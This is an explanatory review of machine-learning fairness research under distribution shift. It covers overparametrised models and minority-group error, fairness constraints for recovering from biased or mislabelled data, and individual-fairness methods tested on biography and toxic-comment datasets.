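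Maity, Roy and colleagues analyse *random-feature models*, which resemble two-layer neural networks. The first layer transforms the inputs in a fixed, random way, and training adjusts only the second. This lets them enlarge the model without changing the inputs. When several models fit the data perfectly, they take the one with the smallest coefficients. They derive an exact formula for the minority's squared error in the limit where the numbers of inputs, random features and training examples all grow in fixed proportion. The error comes from noise in the outcomes, failure to learn the minority's own pattern, and the influence of the majority's data. The last source is new to the analysis, since earlier work had considered only a single group.

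The formula is too complicated to show directly how model size affects error, so they plotted it. Once the model had more random features than training examples, adding more features either reduced its error on the minority group or left it unchanged. Simulations with 10 random runs agreed with the plotted curves.

Maity, Roy and colleagues had first tried ordinary linear regression and found the opposite. When the outcomes contain little noise, a larger linear model can have a higher error on the minority. With more inputs than examples, the smallest-coefficient solution can learn only the part of the pattern in directions present in the data. It misses half of the pattern's squared strength with twice as many inputs as examples, and three quarters with four times as many. A linear model can grow only by taking in more inputs, so the problem gets harder as the model gets larger. They called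 this result unsatisfactory because it contradicted experiments on neural networks, and switched to random features. Their theory therefore explains a known pattern, and its agreement with those experiments does not independently confirm it.

The result also depends on the kind of prediction. In a simulation with yes-or-no labels and 400 training examples, 95% of them from the majority, larger models always made fewer errors on the majority. They made fewer errors on the minority when the two groups' patterns pointed in broadly similar directions, and more when the directions were broadly opposite. According to the 2022 abstract, overparametrisation "always improves" minority performance in the setting studied. In the journal version (2025), Roy, Maity and colleagues limit the claim to regression with features spread uniformly over a sphere, and state that increasing model size improves minority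 performance or does not harm it.

*Subsampling*, which discards majority examples at random until the groups are equal in size, generally helped the minority more. It works on overparametrised models because it changes which examples the model has to fit. In the example with opposite slopes, it would bring the average slope to zero and cut the minority's squared error from 2.56 to 1. But if the majority makes up 80% of the data, subsampling discards 60% of all examples. When the two groups had similar patterns and the model was large, losing data made subsampling slightly worse than ordinary training.

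Maity, Roy and colleagues warn developers not to treat a larger model as a way to help a minority group, and recommend subsampling, or training that minimises the worst group's loss. They did not study how model size interacts with fairness constraints.

### Checking the target population

The 2021 paper ends with advice to "actually check that enforcing fairness is improving model performance in the target domain". Maity and colleagues give the example of a developer who enforces risk parity on a face classifier, trading some accuracy on lighter-skinned people for better accuracy on darker-skinned people. Whether the total number of errors falls depends on who uses the system. Maity and colleagues also suggest using accuracy in the target domain to choose between fairness definitions, since developers often don't know which one to enforce.

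The most direct check is to compare the models on a labelled sample from the target population. Without one, a developer can measure each model's risk for every pair of group and label on held-out training data, then average those risks, weighted by each of several plausible target mixes. The comparison should also include a model reweighted for each mix, since a developer who can name the mixes can train these models too.

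## What happens when the assumptions fail

### Groups whose outcomes are harder to predict

Maity and colleagues' guarantee of recovering the target optimum holds only if that optimum satisfies the fairness constraint. Often it does not, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others'. The best prediction is wrong 5% of the time for a borrower with a 5% chance of default, and 40% of the time for a borrower with a 40% chance. A group with a larger share of 40% borrowers therefore has a higher error rate even under the best possible model, however much data the lender collects.

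Suppose a lender knows only whether an applicant's income is steady or irregular. In both groups, 5% of applicants with steady incomes default, as do 60% of those with irregular incomes. The most accurate model predicts repayment for steady incomes and default for irregular ones, so it errs on 5% and 40% of them. If 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority have steady incomes, its error rates are

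majority: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

minority: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%

This model violates equalised odds too, since it wrongly flags about 10% of the majority's repayers and 39% of the minority's.

Risk parity does a lot of harm here. The groups differ only in their mix of incomes, so a model that ignores group membership can equalise their risks only by erring equally often on steady and irregular incomes. The lowest error rate it can achieve on both is 40%, which requires deliberately flagging many applicants with steady incomes. Error rises from 12% to 40% in the majority and from 26% to 40% in the minority. A model that uses group membership can leave the minority's predictions unchanged and add mistakes in the majority until the majority's error rate also reaches 26%, but this helps neither group.

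Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real disparities. In medicine, for example, unequal living conditions lead to unequal health, so inputs and outcomes are distributed differently across groups. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to describe six ways in which groups can differ, and work out what each implies for the best model that uses the available inputs. None of the six guarantees equal average performance. Only *label shift* guarantees equalised odds, and only if the model does not use group membership. Under label shift, outcomes are more common in some groups, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in every group.

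This exception is of little use to a developer who hopes a constraint will improve accuracy. Under label shift, every model that ignores group membership satisfies equalised odds, including the bad ones. The constraint rules out none of them, so training returns the same model with or without it. In the other settings, the best model can still be fair, but only by numerical coincidence.

Pfohl and colleagues measure how much of a performance gap comes from differences in inputs. They reweight the whole population until its mix of inputs matches one group's, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. In the lending example, reweighting all applicants to 40% steady incomes gives an error rate of 26%, the same as the minority's, so the income mix explains the whole gap. When they applied the method to Californian census records, differences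 in inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting an income above $50,000 than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

A bad model can also produce a match. Suppose a model does badly on irregular incomes because its training data contained few of them. If it ignores group membership, it passes the same test, and the gap looks like an unavoidable result of the income mix. But scarce training data is the problem that Maity and colleagues want a constraint to correct.

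### Missing and mislabelled positives

The analysis so far assumes the data are representative. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a person's chance of appearing in the data depends on both group and outcome, even a model that fits the data perfectly can be wrong about the population. A developer then needs an explicit assumption about how the bias arose.

Blum and Stangl (2019) make such an assumption in *Recovering from Biased Data* and ask whether a fairness constraint can undo the damage. In a hiring version of their model, the best classifier for each group accepts the same fraction p of applicants. Each applicant's true label differs from the best classifier's decision with probability η, which is below one half and the same for everyone. The two groups therefore contain equal shares of qualified people.

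The data on the advantaged group are accurate. In the disadvantaged group, which makes up a share r of the population, a qualified applicant stays in the training data with probability β₊ and an unqualified one with probability β₋. Each remaining qualified applicant then receives the wrong label with probability ν.

As an example of the harm, suppose there are 200 disadvantaged applicants with p = 0.5 and η = 0.2, and the data omit 80% of the qualified ones.

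| | Best classifier accepts | Best classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, full data | 80 | 20 |
| Unqualified, full data | 20 | 80 |
| Qualified, biased data | 16 | 4 |
| Unqualified, biased data | 20 | 80 |

Unqualified applicants now outnumber qualified ones by 20 to 16 among those the best classifier accepts, so unconstrained training rejects the whole group.

*Equal opportunity* requires the model to accept the same fraction of qualified applicants in every group, which means equal true positive rates. The best classifier still satisfies this constraint on the biased data, because whether a qualified applicant is missing doesn't depend on their features. It accepts 80 of 100 qualified applicants in the full data and 16 of 20 in the biased data, which is 80% both times. Random mislabelling leaves the rate unchanged for the same reason. A model that rejects every disadvantaged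 applicant has a true positive rate of zero in that group, so the constraint allows it only if it also rejects every qualified advantaged applicant. Training won't choose such a model when the advantaged group is large and its labels are informative, because the error would be too high.

With unlimited data, Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

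(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The first inequality holds when positive labels outnumber negative ones among the people the best classifier accepts, counting both groups together. If it fails, constrained training rejects everyone. The second holds when negative labels outnumber positive ones among the people the best classifier rejects. If it fails, constrained training accepts everyone.

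These conditions can hold even when the data are heavily biased. With groups of equal size, η = 0.2 and no missing data, the first inequality reduces to 0.6 − 0.8ν > 0, so recovery works as long as fewer than 75% of the disadvantaged group's positives are mislabelled. If that group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, recovery works for any amount of missing data and mislabelling short of total. A smaller disadvantaged group makes recovery easier because the accurate data on the advantaged group then have more weight.

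Equalised odds also recovers the best classifier when positives are missing, but not when they are mislabelled. Suppose the data are complete, but half of the 100 qualified disadvantaged applicants are wrongly labelled unqualified. The best classifier then accepts 60 of the 150 disadvantaged applicants labelled unqualified. Its apparent false positive rate is 40% for this group and 20% for the advantaged group, so equalised odds excludes it. Maity and colleagues enforced equalised odds in their experiments, but they would have needed the weaker constraint on data with this kind of error.

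Reweighting can also fail if it corrects only the share of positive labels. Suppose that a quarter of 800 disadvantaged applicants are qualified and that their features identify them perfectly. Two thirds of the 600 unqualified applicants are missing from the data, and half of the 200 qualified ones are mislabeled as unqualified. Of the 400 remaining records, 100 have positive labels. This is still a quarter, the same share as in the advantaged group, so reweighting changes nothing. But because the qualified applicants' labels are evenly split, a classifier makes as many training errors by accepting them as by rejecting them. An equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier if the disadvantaged group is small enough.

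The result requires both groups to have equal shares of qualified people, and Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. If the best classifier accepted only 20% of disadvantaged applicants, its true positive rate in that group would be 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 50%, compared with 80% in the advantaged group. Equal opportunity would then rule out this classifier even if the data were perfect.

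### Why recovery is exact, and how far it extends

Blum and Stangl remarked that their conditions were tight. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that they are necessary as well as sufficient. Their proof follows what the bias does to probabilities. If a disadvantaged applicant with certain features has a probability q of being qualified, the probability of a positive label in the biased data is

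(1 − ν)q / (q + c(1 − q)), where c = β₋/β₊

In the hiring example, c is 5, so probabilities of 80% and 20% become about 44% and 5%. The ranking of applicants does not change. The usual 50% cut-off rejects them all, but any cut-off between 5% and 44% gives the same decisions as the best classifier. The two inequalities hold exactly when the constraint moves each group's cut-off into the gap between its two probabilities.

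The gap exists because every applicant has a probability of either η or 1 − η. If real applicants' probabilities fill the range in between, a small error in the cut-off changes some decisions. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result in several directions:

- The noise can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed bound under one half. The same conditions are then sufficient.
- For any distribution of data, a classifier can abstain on uncertain cases, which restores the gap. Training under equal opportunity recovers its decisions on the remaining cases, provided these decisions are fair.
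- For any set of allowed models, recovery works if the optimum is fair and does not change when the probabilities shift slightly. The size of the shift that the optimum tolerates, ε, also limits the bias. With ε = 0.05, β₊ must be within 5% of β₋.

The last extension still applies when most of the disadvantaged group is missing from the data, as long as not many more of its positive examples are missing than its negative ones. This is close to ordinary subpopulation shift, apart from some mislabelling.

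Sharma and Deshpande also give exact conditions for demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl had dismissed for both kinds of bias. The new result makes sense for mislabelling, since wrong labels do not change how many people a classifier accepts. It is less clear for missing data. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, a perfect classifier accepts half of each group, but after half of the disadvantaged group's positives are removed, it accepts only a third of those who remain. The classifier then violates demographic parity on the biased data, even though Sharma and Deshpande's inequalities hold. The two results agree only if the acceptance rates also count the missing people.

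Theorem 4.3 of Maity and colleagues overlaps with this work when some positive examples are missing but every label is correct. Risk profiles then stay stable even though the overall share of positives falls. Recovery can still be exact because constant noise puts the best classifier at a corner of the set of fair models.

Theorem 4.3 does not cover mislabelling, because mislabelling changes the risks themselves. But the theorem applies to any loss function, any number of groups and labels, and any change in their shares. Blum and Stangl, like Sharma and Deshpande, consider two groups, yes-or-no labels and particular kinds of bias.

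### When the people within a group change

A lender's new branches might attract younger applicants from every group. The risk profile can then change even if the relation between an applicant's features and the chance of default stays the same. Sun and co-authors studied this kind of covariate shift in a NeurIPS 2022 paper, using individual fairness instead of a group constraint.

In *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, Mukherjee, Petersen and colleagues start with labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the target distribution. They focus on cases where no allowed model matches the true relation between inputs and outcomes. If one did, it would be the best model in both populations, and enough training data would reveal it. Because none does, every allowed model is wrong for some inputs, and which model is best depends on which inputs are common.

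Their method adds a penalty to the training loss. For a model f, the penalty is the average over pairs of people of

K(x, x′) × (f(x) − f(x′))²

where K(x, x′) is large when the two people are similar by the chosen measure. Suppose two biographies differ only in their pronouns and K is 1. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of belonging to a lawyer, the pair contributes 0.16 to the penalty. Equal probabilities contribute nothing. Pairs that link a training example to a target example matter most for the shift, because they pull predictions in the target population towards those for similar people with known labels.

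Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound of the form

target error ≤ C₁ × (training error + λ × penalty on the model) + C₂ × penalty on the true relation

Here error is the model's distance from the true relation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The proof extends predictions from the training examples to the target examples as smoothly as possible. If the model's penalty is small, its target predictions are close to the smooth extension of its training predictions. If its training error is small, that extension is close to the smooth extension of the true training values. If the true relation also has a small penalty, this second extension is close to the truth in the target population.

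The last step requires the true relation to be individually fair. Suppose two people count as similar, but their true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. A model that must treat them alike does best by predicting 0.6 for both, which leaves a squared error of 0.04 on each that more data will not reduce.

The bound also requires training and target examples to be similar enough. If some people in the target population resemble nobody in the training data, the penalty cannot extend what the model learns from that data to them. The result is only an upper bound with unspecified constants, so it does not prove that a model trained with the penalty will outperform one trained without it. An extension allows the true relation to differ between the two populations, but the bound then grows with the difference.

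Another version needs no target examples. It penalises the largest change in prediction that a small change to the inputs can cause, with the size of the input change judged by the fairness measure. The resulting bound holds for every target distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. This penalty closely resembles SenSeI, an earlier method by Yurochkin and Sun.

### Biographies and toxic comments

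Mukherjee and colleagues tested four methods for individual fairness on two text datasets. GLIF uses the pairwise penalty and unlabelled target examples, while SenSeI, SenSR and CLP use only training data. In Bios, one of the datasets, the task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography, and two biographies count as similar if they differ only in names and gender pronouns. The target measure takes the lower of the two genders' accuracies in each occupation and averages it over occupations.

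The Toxicity task is to detect toxic comments. Comments count as similar if they differ only in identity words such as "gay" or "straight". The target measure is the true negative rate, the share of harmless comments that the model leaves unflagged, averaged over groups with equal weight. One version forms the groups from human annotations and the other from identity words. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, measures performance on the original distribution. All figures are percentages, given as means and standard deviations over 10 runs.

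| Method | Bios, worse-served gender | Bios, balanced accuracy | Toxicity, true negatives (annotations) | Toxicity, true negatives (identity words) | Toxicity, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 2.2 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 80.7 ± 0.2 |
| GLIF | 77.6 ± 1.0 | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 87.0 ± 9.8 | 84.5 ± 9.8 | 70.5 ± 7.1 |
| SenSeI | 80.2 ± 0.4 | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 83.5 ± 1.7 | 79.4 ± 1.5 | 79.1 ± 0.5 |
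| SenSR | 80.2 ± 0.4 | 84.2 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 1.1 | 77.2 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| CLP | 79.9 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 0.3 | 81.6 ± 1.7 | 78.0 ± 1.8 | 79.5 ± 0.6 |

The Bios results are more convincing. SenSeI, SenSR and CLP each gained at least two points for the worse-served gender, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. GLIF gained nothing, so the paper's statement that the methods "consistently improve" the target measures is too strong. More individual fairness did not always bring more accuracy, since GLIF's predictions stayed the same for 98.8% of biographies after a change of names and pronouns, compared with 97.7% for SenSeI and 94.2% for the baseline.

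On Toxicity, a model can raise the target measure by flagging fewer comments. A model that flagged nothing would have a true negative rate of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. GLIF has the highest true negative rates, but its balanced accuracy fell by ten points, so it probably missed many more toxic comments. The other three methods lost between 1.2 and 1.6 points of balanced accuracy, and part of their gain may also come from flagging less. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods only with ordinary training, so the experiments do not show whether reweighting would have done as well.

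Some methods for handling shift can also improve fairness. They learn a representation of the inputs that has the same distribution in both populations. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two groups, such as men and women, as the two populations. They assume that group membership adds a fixed amount to the inputs and that the relevant attributes are distributed alike in both groups. Any linear representation that matches the two distributions must ignore the group's contribution, so people with the same relevant attributes receive the same treatment, apart from noise. In the experiments, the best of three such methods raised the share of unchanged predictions from 94.2% to 95.5% on Bios and from 62.1% to 65.4% on Toxicity. SenSeI reached 97.7% and 77.3%, but it needs a measure of similarity, while the other three methods need only a way to split the data into groups.
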